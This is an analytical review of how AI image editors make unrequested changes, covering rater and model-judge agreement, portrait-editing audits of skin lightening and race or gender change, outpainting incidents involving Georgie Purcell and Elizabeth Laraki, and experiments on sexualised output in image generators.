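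Five people rated the same 300 outputs and agreed with one another 82.1% of the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash matched their majority verdict on 87.0% of outputs, with a kappa of 0.60. The open model Qwen3-VL matched it on 71.9%, with a kappa of 0.37. Gemini's percentage is higher than the agreement between people, but that doesn't make it a better rater than a person, because the majority verdict of five people is steadier than any one person's. Gemini's kappa also implies that chance alone would have produced about 68% agreement with the majority.

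These figures probably overstate how well both people and models detect subtle changes. Four fifths of the outputs came from photographs treated to resist editing, and editing many of these photographs produces obvious damage. In a larger set of ratings, people accepted 89% of FLUX.2's edits within an existing scene when the photograph was untreated, and fewer than 1% when VETO had protected it. Raters can also agree that an edit failed but have different reasons for thinking so, so 82.1% is not their rate of agreement about unrequested changes.

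On untreated photographs, Gemini sometimes accepted more edits than people did and sometimes fewer. It accepted 79% of FLUX.2's edits on one benchmark, compared with 67% for people, and 79% of the within-scene edits, compared with 89% for people. The protocols differed slightly because Gemini also received written descriptions of the original and intended scenes.

TECCI's raters had a harder task, scoring ordinary edits on a five-point scale. Even after the researchers removed the least consistent raters, agreement averaged 0.58 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

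### What ratings and pixel scores each catch

Ratings are most useful where the meaning of a change matters more than its size. They can catch faults that region-based scores miss, such as lightened skin inside the mask or a face slimmed during a style change, and only ratings work on outpainted areas. Raters can also describe the direction of a change, such as whether a face now looks younger, and the audits of portrait editing rely on these descriptions.

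Pixel scores are better at detecting changes that look natural. In the judge audit, making a picture 20% brighter lowered the detail-preservation score by only 0.1 to 0.3 points out of 10, and a similar increase in saturation changed it by less than 0.1. Huang and colleagues reasonably treat a small change in score as a sign of robustness, because the requested edit was intact. But if the user asked only for glasses, the brightening is an unrequested change. It moves a mid-grey pixel from 128 to about 154, which corresponds to a PSNR of about 20 dB, far lower than for a shift nobody would notice. A pixel score also does not depend on the order of the pictures or on what the prompt claims about other reviewers.

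Pixel comparison and human judgement work better together than either does alone. *Every Edit Its Own Budget* gave raters zoomed crops and dashed boxes so that they could judge objects covering less than 1% of the picture, but those aids pointed to the requested edit. To find unrequested changes, researchers could use a pixel comparison to locate the largest differences outside the target, then show people those areas at full size and ask whether the differences follow from the request.

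## Controlled audits of portrait editing

A rater who sees one edited portrait may notice that the face has become lighter, but can't tell whether the editor does this to some people more than others. Testing that requires a controlled audit, which applies the same instructions to portraits that differ in known ways. *Evaluating Demographic Misrepresentation in Image-to-Image Portrait Editing* (Seo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) audits three editors that anyone can download: FLUX.2-dev, Step1X-Edit-v1p2 and Qwen-Image-Edit-2511.

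### One portrait for each combination of race, gender and age

Seo and colleagues took their source portraits from FairFace, a public collection of face photographs labelled by race, gender and age. They chose one portrait for each of the 84 combinations of seven racial groups, two genders and six age bands. Each editor applied 20 instructions to every portrait, which gave 5,040 outputs in total.

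Ten instructions placed the person in a job, such as chief executive, politician, cleaner or fashion model. The other ten suggested a vulnerability, such as a disability, old age or a need for free meals. None of the 20 asked for a change of race or gender.

The audit looked for two failures. In soft erasure, the editor returns a picture but ignores or weakens the requested edit. In stereotype replacement, it adds a stereotyped demographic attribute that the instruction didn't mention, for example by changing a person's gender when asked to show them as a cleaner. Only stereotype replacement is an unrequested change as defined here.

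Two vision-language judges, Gemini 3.0 Flash Preview and GPT-5-mini, scored each output from 1 to 5. For skin tone, 3 means no change and higher scores mean lighter skin. For race and gender, 1 means no change and 5 means a complete change.

| Editor | Soft erasure | Race changed | Mean skin-tone score | Mean gender-change score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 6.2% | 13.4% | 3.70 | 1.41 |
| Step1X-Edit-v1p2 | 21.6% | 8.0% | 3.51 | 1.28 |
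| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | 3.0% | 9.2% | 3.52 | 1.20 |

Skin was lighter than in the source portrait in 62% to 71% of outputs, depending on the editor. The share was 72% to 75% for Indian and Black portraits, 54% for East Asian portraits and 44% for White portraits. Race changed in 14% of outputs from Indian portraits, 6% from East Asian portraits and 1% from White portraits. Apparent age changed little on average.

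### How much lighter?

Seo and colleagues combined the two judges' scores in a way that inflates the lightening figure. When the scores differed by one point, they averaged them and rounded up. An output counted as lighter if one judge saw no change (3) and the other saw slightly lighter skin (4), but as unchanged if one saw no change and the other saw slightly darker skin (2). A single judge could therefore be enough for a "lighter" result, while a "darker" result usually took both. The rounding would explain the gap between groups only if the judges disagreed more often about some groups than others.

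People also rated 500 of the outputs, with three raters for each. On those outputs, the judges' average skin-tone scores ranged from 3.46 to 3.64 across editors, while the human averages ranged from 3.18 to 3.22. If both used the same scale, people saw about a third as much lightening.

The human raters may not have recorded whether skin became lighter or darker. The paper describes its two rating scales as identical, but its appendix gives the human question as "Did the skin tone change unintentionally?", with answers running from no to "Yes, significantly". Those answers would record only the size of a change. The raters also agreed poorly with one another (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.23 to 0.46, depending on the question).

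Human raters' skin-tone scores differed significantly between racial groups, and their scores for race change were close to the judges' scores. These results support the finding that outcomes were uneven, but less strongly than fully independent ratings would, because both the judges and the human raters had demographic information about the person in the source portrait.

### Jobs and gender

A supplementary test used 50 sentences from WinoBias, a set of sentences that researchers wrote to expose gender stereotypes in language software. Half concern jobs stereotyped as male and half concern jobs stereotyped as female. Seo and colleagues paired each sentence with a portrait of a man and a portrait of a woman, and checked whether the person shown in the job had the stereotypical gender. FLUX.2-dev followed the stereotype in 84% of cases and Qwen-Image-Edit in 86%, against the 50% they expected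 from an unbiased editor. (They left out Step1X-Edit because it can't take two pictures at once.)

These rates are weak evidence of stereotyping, because most of the sentences state the gender. Of the 25 sentences about male-coded jobs, 19 contain "he" or "his". In one sentence about a female-coded job, the chief thanks the nurse "because she gave excellent care", so an editor that shows the nurse as a woman is following the sentence. The right baseline is therefore well above 50%, and a fair test would need the same sentences with the pronouns swapped or removed.

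The main audit is better evidence because its instructions refer only to "the person" or "the individual". Its gender-change scores were low on average but above 1 for every editor, and the human averages were slightly higher than the judges'.

### A prior about race or a prior about photographs?

Seo and colleagues attribute the pattern to a learned prior that makes White-looking faces the default. The race-change results are the best evidence for this. If the editors were just redrawing faces inaccurately, some White portraits should have come out looking like members of another group, but almost none did. However, the race score measures how much a person's appearance changed, not which group they came to resemble more.

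Brighter lighting is a more ordinary possible cause of the lightening. Many of the instructions imply a new setting, such as a politician addressing the public or a fashion model posing for a polished picture. Photographs of these scenes often have bright frontal light, which makes the same skin look lighter. *True to Tone?* (2026), a study of computer-rendered virtual humans, found that frontal lighting tended to lighten the rendered skin, and that errors in skin tone grew as the original skin got darker. An editor could therefore lighten dark skin more than fair skin without any preference for White faces.

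Some of the effect is probably a general brightening, which would also help explain the 44% figure for White portraits, since a default towards White faces gives no obvious reason to lighten people who already look White. The brightening could itself come from a learned prior if the training pictures of executives and models were mostly well lit, but that prior would be about photographs rather than race. Lighting is a much poorer explanation for changes in the shape of someone's nose or eyes.

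The number of source portraits also limits what the audit can show. Each racial group's 720 outputs come from only 12 faces, 60 from each. Two Indian portraits that changed race every time would produce a rate of 17%, higher than the 14% observed. That probably isn't what happened, because on FLUX.2-dev race changed in at least 15% of outputs for five of the six non-White groups. Still, 12 faces are too few to rank those groups or to rule out differences in exposure between the source photographs, which Seo and colleagues checked for even lighting by eye.

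### Describing the person before giving the instruction

Seo and colleagues also tested a remedy that needs no retraining. A vision-language model describes the skin tone, face shape, eyes, nose, lips, hair and any distinctive features in the source portrait, and this description is placed before the editing instruction. One description begins with a request to maintain the person's "deep brown skin with warm undertones". The descriptions avoid racial labels, which might trigger the associations that the remedy is meant to counter.

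They reran 500 edits with such descriptions. The table shows the judges' results for FLUX.2-dev, the editor that had changed race most often.

| Source portraits | Race changed without a description | Fall in race-change score with one |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 16.7% | 1.48 |
| Indian | 18.5% | 1.23 |
| Latino | 15.1% | 1.08 |
| Southeast Asian | 15.1% | 0.88 |
| Middle Eastern | 17.9% | 0.79 |
| East Asian | 9.6% | 0.56 |
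| White | about 1% | 0.06 |

The drops in score are too large to be averages over all the rerun edits. FLUX.2-dev's mean race-change score on the sample was 1.62 before the remedy, and the lowest possible score is 1, so even a perfect remedy could lower the mean by only 0.62. The seven drops average 0.87. They may cover only cases where race had visibly changed, since one passage in the appendix says the reruns were of such cases. If so, they show how much the remedy helps when an edit would otherwise visibly change race, but not how much it helps a typical user.

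Human ratings of the same 500 pairs, across all three editors, showed a smaller benefit. With the description, scores on a five-point scale fell by 0.14 for race change, 0.17 for gender change and 0.12 for skin tone. Edit success fell by 0.43, about three times the gain in preserving race.

Part of that gain may therefore come from outputs that are closer to copies of the original portraits. Comparing only pairs in which both edits succeeded equally well would show how much of the gain remains.

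Seo and colleagues treat the remedy's uneven benefit as further evidence of a default towards White faces. They reject the objection that White portraits had no room to improve, because some of those had changed too. But only about 1% had, so there was almost nothing to correct. The uneven benefit therefore mostly reflects the inequality in the original results and adds little independent evidence about its cause.

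### What happens with plainer requests

Instructions that don't change the setting would help to separate a prior about race from one about lighting. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (Nair, Pandit and Kerner, 2026) used such instructions, for example to change a hairstyle, add a hat or turn the head. An older audit, *New Job, New Gender?* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024), is closer to Seo and colleagues' design but measures skin tone from the pixels.

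| Audit | Source photographs | Requests | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seo and colleagues | 84, one per demographic combination | 20 jobs and vulnerabilities | Scores from model judges and people |
| Nair and colleagues | 1,066 of celebrities | Hair, accessories and pose, four edits in a row | Face recognition, and a count of extra changes |
| Wang and colleagues | 54, three per demographic combination | 228 jobs, traits, objects and activities | Average brightness of facial skin, and software that estimates gender and age |

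Nair and colleagues evaluated about a million images from six editors. Face-recognition software compared each output with other photographs of the same celebrity. For most editors, outputs across the four edits were on average 22% to 33% less similar to those photographs than the original was. Only FLUX.1-dev preserved dark-skinned people's identity consistently worse than other people's across every type of edit. It is not representative of the other editors, because its developers built it mainly to generate pictures and it lost more than 80% of the similarity regardless of skin tone.

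This may not conflict with the finding that race changes were so uneven, because the two audits measure different things. Face-recognition software is designed to recognise people in different light, so lightened skin may barely affect its results. The audits also used different editors, with Nair and colleagues testing earlier FLUX and Qwen models. Celebrities may also be easier to preserve if an editor was trained on many pictures of them. The comparison is consistent with the idea that requests involving jobs and social situations cause much of the racial change, but establishing that would require testing both kinds of request on the same portraits and editors.

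The editors made about 25 unrequested changes per 100 instructions, such as straightening someone's hair when asked only for a bob cut. Portraits of dark-skinned men received the most in nearly every comparison. When given a mixture of edit types, FLUX.1 Kontext-Pro made 41 unrequested changes per 100 edits for dark-skinned men, compared with 24 per 100 for light-skinned men.

Part of the gap between men and women may arise because two of the audit's eight features are beards and moustaches, so more features can change on a man's face. That doesn't explain the gap between dark-skinned and light-skinned men. Counting errors might, because the audit relies on Gemini 2.5 Flash to describe each picture, and its descriptions matched those of human annotators only about 80% of the time. Nair and colleagues don't report whether Gemini made more mistakes on some groups than on others.

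BiasPainter, an audit by Wang and colleagues, found that edits could lighten or darken skin, depending on the request. One point on their scale equals 20 levels of grey, and the average difference between Black and White people in the source photographs was 30 levels. InstructPix2Pix lightened skin by 1.20 points (24 levels) when given the word "CEO". It darkened skin by 2.18 points (44 levels) for "bartender" and by 1.62 points (32 levels) for "taxi driver".

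An editor that lightened everyone's skin would not produce this pattern. Stereotypes about who does which job could explain it, but so could lighting, since bars and the insides of cars are often dim. Measuring pixels removes the judge's opinion but doesn't separate these two explanations. To do that, an audit would have to estimate the light in each picture and correct for it before comparing skin tones.

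Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy than a full description, adding an instruction to keep the same gender, race and age as the input image. For the jobs with the most extreme scores, the average bias score fell from 0.98 to 0.40 in Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only from 1.08 to 0.85 in InstructPix2Pix. Some of this improvement would probably have happened without the instruction, because jobs chosen for their extreme scores tend to score less extremely on a second run.

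### Cultural defaults

*Exposing Blindspots* (2025), which shares several researchers with the portrait audit, offers more direct evidence that image models have a default. Its text-to-image experiment compared pictures generated for six countries with pictures from prompts that named no country. Across five models, the pictures without a country most closely resembled those for the United States. This supports the idea that several model families that also include editors have a cultural prior, but it doesn't show how strongly that prior affects edits to a photograph.

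The study's editing experiment applied the same instruction, to represent a particular subject and country, five times in a row. Raters from each country scored their own country's pictures for image quality and cultural representation. Their combined scores fell sharply over the five rounds for most pairings of editor and country, while CLIPScore, an automatic measure of how well a picture matches its prompt, stayed flat or rose slightly. Since the human score averages image quality and cultural representation, some of the fall may be the loss of quality that Tang and colleagues saw when they copied pictures repeatedly. The study's separate automatic test of cultural content also declined, which suggests that the loss was not only in image quality.

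## Incident reports and newsroom tests

None of the portrait audits tested outpainting, which extends a picture beyond its border and can invent clothing. The two best-documented cases of invented clothing come from 2024. In both, an organisation published an altered photograph of a woman and said that software had extended a cropped portrait.

### Georgie Purcell's dress

In January 2024, the Australian network Nine introduced a story about duck hunting with an altered picture of Georgie Purcell, a member of the Victorian state parliament. The white dress she wore in the original photograph had been replaced with a top and skirt that exposed her midriff. Purcell posted the two pictures together, and The New Daily's *Adobe casts doubt on Nine’s photo-editing excuse* quotes her complaint that the altered version also enlarged her breasts. She added that she couldn't imagine this happening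 to a male MP.

Nine apologised the same day. Its Melbourne news director, Hugh Nailon, said that staff had resized a picture found online and that Photoshop's automation had produced a version that didn't match the original. *An AI-generated image of a Victorian MP raises wider questions* (2024), from the Australian broadcaster ABC, reports that Nine told the ABC it had used generative expand, Photoshop's outpainting feature, on a local newspaper's photograph tightly cropped above Purcell's waist.

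Nobody disputes that Nine aired the picture or that the clothing in it was wrong. The cause is less certain, because the explanation comes from Nine, which had to apologise for the error. Purcell accepted the apology but told the ABC she wasn't sure she believed the explanation.

Adobe, which makes Photoshop, replied that "any changes to this image would have required human intervention and approval". The New Daily took this to mean that the generative features could not have made the edit by themselves. But Adobe's statement would be true even if the software invented the midriff, because someone has to extend the canvas, pick one of the three fills that Photoshop offers and keep it. The statement does undercut another claim that The New Daily attributes to Nine, that no staff member was behind the alteration, since somebody must at least have accepted the fill.

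The approval step also affects how often a bad fill reaches the public. Suppose 30% of the fills for a portrait are too revealing and the three options vary independently. At least one option will be too revealing 66% of the time, but all three will be only 3% of the time. An attentive operator would almost always have an acceptable option, while a hurried one who takes the first would publish an overly revealing picture 30% of the time.

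### Elizabeth Laraki's blouse

In October 2024, Elizabeth Laraki, a designer who had worked at Google and Facebook, saw her photograph in an advertisement for a conference where she was due to speak. Her blouse was open further than in the original, and a hint of a bra showed underneath. She first thought a person had done it. News18's *'Unbuttoned Blouse, Added Bra'* (2024) quotes her post that "someone edited my photo to unbutton my blouse".

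The organiser apologised and took the advertisements down. He told Laraki, by her account, that the woman running the conference's social media had taken a square crop from its website, needed a taller picture and used an AI tool to expand it. The tool generated everything below the crop.

Laraki published both versions, so the alteration is well documented. The organiser's explanation is second-hand and does not name the tool, so the AI Incident Database's *Alleged AI-Generated Photo Alteration Leads to Inappropriate Modifications in Speaker's Conference Picture* lists the developer as unknown. His explanation is plausible, since making a square portrait taller is an ordinary use of outpainting, but it is so far uncorroborated.

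### What an expand tool leaves alone

The complaint about Purcell's breasts is hard to reconcile with Nine's account. Generative expand treats the blank canvas as a mask. As a reader explained in a comment on the Australian news site Crikey, it draws new pixels only there and in a narrow strip where the old and new parts meet. If Nine's crop ended just above the waist, Purcell's chest was already in the picture, and the tool should have left most of it unchanged.

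This has several possible explanations. The crop may have ended higher than Nine said, a staff member may have stretched the picture or made a second edit, or the chest may not have changed and only looked larger above an invented waist. The extent of the crop caused confusion at the time. A commenter on TV Tonight's *Were AI tools to blame in Nine photo error after all?* objected that the source already showed the midriff, but according to an update in reply, Nine had used a cropped version.

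Comparing the pictures would give better evidence of what happened than the statements do. Anyone with Nine's crop and the broadcast graphic could scale one to fit the other and subtract one from the other. An outpainted picture should match its source everywhere inside the crop, except for compression noise and the fringe at the crop's edge. If the chest differs, something other than outpainting changed it.

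The same check would help with Laraki's advertisement. Readers quoted by News18 noticed that her shirt pockets and the medallion on her necklace were missing. Outpainting could explain this if they lay below the square crop, because the tool would never have received them, but it can't be the whole explanation if they lay inside the crop.

All this assumes that the tool copies the original pixels. An instruction-based editor given the prompt "make this photo taller" could also redraw the chest or the necklace. Nine named a tool that works on the blank area. The conference's tool is unknown, so it could have redrawn the whole photo.

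### Why incidents don't give a rate

Both cases became news because the woman in the picture saw it, had the original and had an audience. Nobody reports the extended portraits that came out well, and most of the bad ones probably go unreported too. Crikey put the number of Photoshop users at up to 33 million. If 1% of 33 million users each extended one portrait in a year, they would produce 330,000 pictures. A fault rate of one in a thousand would mean 330 bad fills, and a rate of one in ten would mean 33,000. Two well-known incidents are compatible with either rate, so they can't be used to estimate how common the fault is.

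Publicity may also exaggerate the difference in how these tools treat women and men. If an AI editor opened a button on a man's shirt in a conference advertisement, he might not notice, and newspapers would be unlikely to report it. The incidents therefore show that an organisation can publish a sexualised picture of a woman without, by its own account, meaning to, but finding out whether the tool treats women differently requires running it on pictures of both women and men.

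### Six politicians in Photoshop

Cam Wilson tested Photoshop for Crikey shortly after the Purcell broadcast. He installed a fresh copy on a new Adobe account and collected photographs of six Australian politicians, three women and three men. He looked for pictures taken from a similar angle and cropped just below the chest, with some of the politicians dressed formally and others casually. He then extended each picture downwards and looked only at the first three options. He left the prompt empty, so nothing he typed could have suggested the clothing that Photoshop generated.

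| Source photograph | What Photoshop added |
|---|---|
| Georgie Purcell, apparently the crop that Nine used | Bikini briefs or tiny shorts |
| Pauline Hanson in Parliament | A short dress and bare legs |
| Pauline Hanson, Facebook profile picture | A bare midriff and sports tights |
| Jacinta Allan, professional headshot | Briefs |
| Jacinta Allan in a blouse, newspaper photograph | Trousers |
| Anthony Albanese, Peter Dutton and Adam Bandt in suits | Suits |
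| The men in T-shirts | Jeans or other full-length trousers |

The first row gives Nine's account some support, because it shows that Photoshop could produce a revealing fill from what looks like the same crop. But the test produced briefs instead of the skirt that viewers saw, so it didn't reproduce the broadcast picture.

Wilson called the experiment "far from scientific". It included few attempts and few people, the photographs still varied a good deal, and men's formal clothes differ from women's. He still concluded that it proved Photoshop will suggest, without prompting, more revealing clothing than women are wearing, which is fair as a claim about what can happen.

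Luck is not a very good explanation for the difference between Wilson's results for women and men, even with a sample this small. Four of the five photographs of women in the table led to revealing clothing. Wilson doesn't say how many photographs of men he used, but if each man appeared once in a suit and once in a T-shirt, there were 11 photographs in total. If gender had no effect, all four revealing results would fall among the women about 1.5% of the time. This calculation treats the photographs as independent, which is not quite right because two of them show the same woman.

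The finding that the tool "never" gave men revealing clothing rests on a small sample. Three options for each of six photographs would give 18 fills of men. A tool that gave men revealing clothing in 15% of fills would still produce none in 18 fills about 5% of the time. The test is consistent with a large gap between women and men, but it can't measure the gap precisely. It also describes Photoshop at the start of 2024, not the models Adobe offers now.

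### Clothes that the crop implies

The more serious objection is that the men's photographs gave stronger clues about the missing half than the women's did. A man in a jacket and tie is very likely to be wearing suit trousers, but a blouse can go with trousers, a skirt or a dress. So even a model with no tendency to sexualise women would give them more varied clothing than men in suits, and would show some of them with bare legs.

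This explains some of Wilson's results better than others. Hanson's short dress could plausibly continue formal clothing, though it is an odd guess for someone in Parliament. Sports tights might suit a casual profile picture. Briefs under a professional headshot are much harder to explain this way, since hardly anyone wears only briefs below the waist for one. The men's results are also hard to reconcile with the objection, because people wear T-shirts with shorts or swimming trunks as well as jeans, yet Photoshop chose full-length trousers every time. The test lacks a comparison image of a woman in the same T-shirt, cropped at the same height in front of the same background.

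The height of the crop matters. Thomson (2024), a visual communication researcher at RMIT University in Melbourne, explained that when Photoshop extends a picture showing Purcell from head to hips, it continues the dress. When the crop stops at the neck or mid-torso, it must generate much more, and the results vary more widely. This is consistent with a tighter crop leaving more to the learned prior. Small differences in where Wilson cropped his pictures could therefore have affected the results.

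The ABC ran a small test with an even tighter crop. It uploaded a photograph, cropped just above the chin, of a male employee who had consented. Generative expand produced several different torsos. One wore a buttoned-up shirt, another had several top buttons undone, and one had a jumble of fingers at the end of the arms.

One subject can't show a difference between men and women. But the same kind of tool that opened buttons in Laraki's picture also opened a man's shirt, so opened buttons alone are weak evidence that a model sexualises women in particular. The invented underwear in Laraki's picture and the briefs in Wilson's test are stronger evidence. Anyone counting such cases would need to decide in advance how many open buttons make a fill sexualised, and apply that rule to both sexes.

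If the skew is real, the training images are an obvious possible source. Adobe told the ABC that it trained the models behind generative expand on Adobe Stock images, openly licensed material and works whose copyright had expired. A Crikey reader argued that stock libraries lean towards images that appeal to advertisers, which could include women in skimpy clothes. That is reasonable, but nobody in these reports had examined the library. Shaanan Cohney, a technology researcher at the University of Melbourne, told the ABC that it was very hard to know which stereotypes the images contained without more information.

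### Altered faces

More recent reports mostly concern faces and skin, and they vary in how much is known about the request. The clearest is a first-person account from July 2026, Marie Claire's *AI Edited My Face Without Asking. At First I Laughed It Off*. The journalist Mischa Anouk Smith posed with an arm out as if holding a leash, and her boyfriend asked an AI tool to add a dalmatian. The tool added the dog but also gave Smith straight white teeth, smoother skin, higher cheekbones and tidier eyebrows. She doesn't give the exact wording of the prompt or clearly identify the tool, but by her account the request was about a dog, which doesn't require changing her face. Her boyfriend hadn't noticed the difference, which is another reason to think that most such changes go unreported.

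Rhiannon Morgan, who has a rare genetic skin condition, found a picture of herself in a workplace newsletter with smooth skin and without the redness and hard skin on her hands. According to Tech Times UK's *'I Don't Know Who That Person Is'* (2026), her workplace had reportedly used AI only to rearrange the pictures. If so, the smoothing was an unrequested change, but the cause is unconfirmed. The design company Canva said it does not automatically retouch photographs and was looking into what had happened.

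Tests by BBC Wales in October 2026 had similar-looking results, though the request was very different. According to Tech Times UK, the broadcaster gave five AI tools photographs of people with visible differences, such as scars, birthmarks and skin conditions, and told them to "make this person normal". ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok removed the differences from the first photograph and left the clothing and hair unchanged. Claude and Meta AI refused. With a second photograph, Gemini refused as well, but ChatGPT and Grok complied again.

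These edits should not count as unrequested changes. The instruction didn't mention scars, but it asked for a more "normal" person, and it is hard to see what else in these pictures the word could refer to. The edits would even do fairly well on a preservation benchmark, since the clothes and hair stayed the same. The tests are better evidence of which requests the companies allow and how their models depict a "normal" person. A test of unrequested change would use the same photographs with an unrelated instruction, such as replacing the background, and check whether the scars remained.

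Young (2026), in *ChatGPT and Grok remove hijabs from images in Guardian chatbot tests*, reports that both chatbots removed a woman's hijab when asked to, which is plainly a requested edit. Gemini removed the hijab when asked to make the woman look "more western". That prompt did not specify what to change, so the result reveals an association between "western" and an uncovered head. It is debatable whether the user requested the hijab's removal in this case.

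Some incident reports don't include the request made to the AI editor. In September 2026, Stanford University confirmed that its housing and dining department had used AI to alter a photograph of students for a banner. *University confirms use of AI-edited photo amid controversy* (Xu, 2026) reports that the edit put the students in Stanford merchandise, slimmed two of their faces and changed a third student's race and gender. The third student, Billy Ramirez, was replaced with an AI-generated Black woman, according to ABC News' *Students outraged after Stanford University uses AI to alter race* (2026).

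The default towards White faces that Seo and colleagues proposed to explain the race changes in their audit does not explain the banner, in which a Hispanic man became a Black woman. A member of staff may have asked for a more diverse group, or for a different person in Ramirez's place. The merchandise was probably deliberate too, given what the banner was for. The slimmer faces look more like a side effect, since editors so often beautify people, but someone could have asked for those as well. Stanford said in its statement that the alteration broke university policy, but not what the department had asked the tool to do, so there is no way to tell which of the changes were unrequested.

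## Experiments on sexualised output

The Purcell and Laraki cases and Crikey's Photoshop test make it likely that outpainting tools sometimes invent revealing clothes. Controlled experiments are needed to test whether this happens more often to women than to men in otherwise similar pictures, and whether a learned prior, rather than the visible context, causes any gap.

An editor given just a photograph can respond to a person's gender only through visible features, such as the face or hair. A useful experiment therefore tests whether the gender gap in sexualised output remains when the clothing, setting and crop are the same. If it does, the model is generating clothes based on how people with similar faces dress in its training pictures.

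We found no controlled audit of a current editor or outpainting tool that answers this question, although one may exist. The experiments below each cover part of the question, using other kinds of image model.

### Completing portraits cropped at the neck

The experiment most like outpainting is also the oldest. In *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, Steed and Caliskan (2020) used computer-generated portraits of five women and five men to avoid harming real people. They cropped each portrait below the neck and had a model complete it eight times, giving 40 completions for each gender.

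The model, iGPT, treats a picture as a row of pixels and predicts each pixel from the ones before it, much as a language model predicts the next word. It is not a diffusion editor. The version in this test worked at only 32 by 32 pixels and was trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million pictures taken mostly from the web.

Of the completions for women, 52.5% (21 of 40) showed a bikini or a low-cut top. Of those for men, 7.5% (3 of 40) showed a bare chest or a low-cut top, while 42.5% (17 of 40) showed a suit or other work clothes.

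The crop removed nearly all the clothing, so this experiment avoids the Crikey test's problem of unequal clothing clues. iGPT still put many of the men in suits. The result is good evidence that this model dressed women and men differently because of their faces and hair.

The test is weaker evidence about the size of the gap. Steed and Caliskan call it a qualitative case study, and a neckline in a picture this small is only a few pixels wide. Completions of the same face may also resemble one another. Each face had eight completions, so the 21 revealing ones for women must have come from at least three of the five women, but the three for men could all have come from one man.

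One suggested explanation is that the gap reflects the sexualised portrayal of people, especially women, in internet images. The gap would then be a learned prior, but testing this would require counting how often people in ImageNet wear different kinds of clothing, or retraining the model on a different mix of pictures.

Most of the paper is about a different test, which checks, for example, whether the model's internal representations of men are closer to those of offices than to those of homes. The representations that iGPT uses to predict the next pixel showed very little significant bias on this test, but the pictures it completed were heavily skewed. An audit of sexualised fills therefore has to look at the pictures a model produces.

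### Changing only the word "woman"

Newer experiments use text-to-image models, which generate images from a written prompt, without a source photograph. These models can't produce a sexualised fill in the strict sense, but the experiments can show what a model adds when the prompt doesn't specify clothing.

In *Strike a POSE Auditing and Undoing Gender Depiction Bias in Text-to-Image Generation*, Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) generated pairs of pictures with Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 3.5, FLUX.1-dev and PixArt-Σ. The pictures in each pair started from the same random noise, and their prompts differed only in the word "man" or "woman". A vision-language model, instructed not to infer the person's gender, then described each picture.

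When the prompt specified only a realistic photograph of a man or a woman, bare shoulders were about 60 percentage points more common in the pictures of women. The gap disappeared when the prompt also included an occupation, because the people then wore work clothes.

Since only one word differed, setting and visible clothing can't explain the gap. The models must have learned to dress women and men differently. However, bare shoulders aren't necessarily sexual, since a summer dress or a vest would also count.

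The effect of naming an occupation fits the earlier calculation, in which a strip of cloth at the edge of a crop made a strapless top much less likely. A prompt that implies a kind of clothing makes the output depend less on the prior. Outpainting tools may behave the same way when a crop shows part of a uniform, but this experiment didn't test that.

Chakraborty and colleagues also found that stronger guidance widened another gap between the genders. They scored how closely each picture matched the way a generator usually depicts women, for example posing for the camera instead of working. On FLUX.1-dev, the gap in this score rose from 0.41 to 0.60 when they raised guidance from 2.5 to 5. The theory predicts this when a prompt makes a stereotype more likely than usual. The score covers posture, gaze, activity, framing and objects but not clothing, so it doesn't show that guidance makes clothes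 more revealing.

*Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) had earlier found a similar pattern in Stable Diffusion, using prompts that differed only in their gender words. Objects named in the prompt appeared about equally often for each gender, but the frequency of objects that the prompt didn't mention, particularly clothing, differed significantly.

*When Image Generation Goes Wrong* (2024) infers that the training data of several Stable Diffusion models contained more female than male nudity. In the models' nude pictures, the genitals were out of frame or covered in 54% of the pictures of men but only 18% of those of women. The models also sometimes gave male figures female anatomy, but never the reverse. The inference is reasonable, but it relies on the outputs alone, and the paper doesn't give a rate for nudity that nobody requested.

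### Optimising noise against a reward model

A reward model that scores a generator's pictures can also introduce a skew after the generator has finished its training. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Bias at the End of the Score* with three text-to-image models that turn noise into a picture in a single step.

They kept each generator fixed and changed only the starting noise. The generator makes a picture, and the reward model scores it. The software then calculates which small change to the noise would raise the score, makes that change, and generates the picture again. Each round computes

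new noise = old noise + η × the gradient of [K(noise) + λ × R(G(noise, prompt), prompt)]

Here G is the generator, R is the reward model's score, and the gradient is the direction in which the quantity in brackets rises fastest. η sets the size of each change, λ sets the weight of the score, and K restrains how the noise changes. After 100 rounds, the same prompt produces a picture with a higher score from the reward model.

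The prompts were requests for a full-body photo of a female or male person. Some also included one of six racial or ethnic groups, one of 35 everyday contexts (such as riding a bike or eating a pizza), or both. None of the example prompts included a request for revealing clothes.

Abdel Magid and colleagues measured each picture in two ways before and after the optimisation. A classifier sorted it into four levels of sexual content, and they counted every level above "neutral" as sexual. Separate software measured skin exposure:

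skin exposure = area of body skin ÷ (area of body skin + face + clothing + hair)

Suppose body skin makes up 20% of a woman's visible area, clothing 65%, and her face and hair 15%. If optimisation replaces her shirt with a bikini top, body skin might rise to 50% and clothing fall to 35%, which would raise her skin exposure from 0.2 to 0.5.

PickScore, a reward model trained on people's choices between generated pictures, had the largest effect. Optimising against it raised the rate of sexual content by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male subjects. Skin exposure also rose 2.3 times as much for female subjects as for male subjects. Of all the pairings of generator and reward model, a version of PixArt-α with PickScore showed the largest increase in sexual content, at 25 percentage points.

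A classifier may be more likely to rate a woman's body as sexual than a man's, a risk that Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge. But counting skin pixels doesn't depend on that rating, and the two measures agree, so bias in the classifier can't explain the whole gap. The 19 points include pictures that the classifier rated only slightly sexual, so they are not a rate of nudity.

The prompts for women and men were alike, so this is good evidence of a gap between the two. The cause is harder to isolate. The reward model determines which pictures score well, and the generator determines which pictures a small change in the noise can reach. PickScore had the largest overall effect on all three generators, so the reward model clearly matters, but the generators' priors may also have made revealing pictures of women easier to reach.

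One possible explanation is PickScore's training data, which came from a web app where anonymous users typed their own prompts and picked the result they preferred. If many of them wanted sexual pictures of women, a model trained on their choices could learn to give higher scores to pictures that show more bare skin. A direct test would compare PickScore's scores for pictures of the same person in more and less revealing clothes. The matched pictures in this study varied in race and gender instead.

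Developers also use reward models to train some editors, which changes the editors' weights. This experiment changed only the noise, and none of its generators edited a photograph, so the size of the effect on an editor is unknown.

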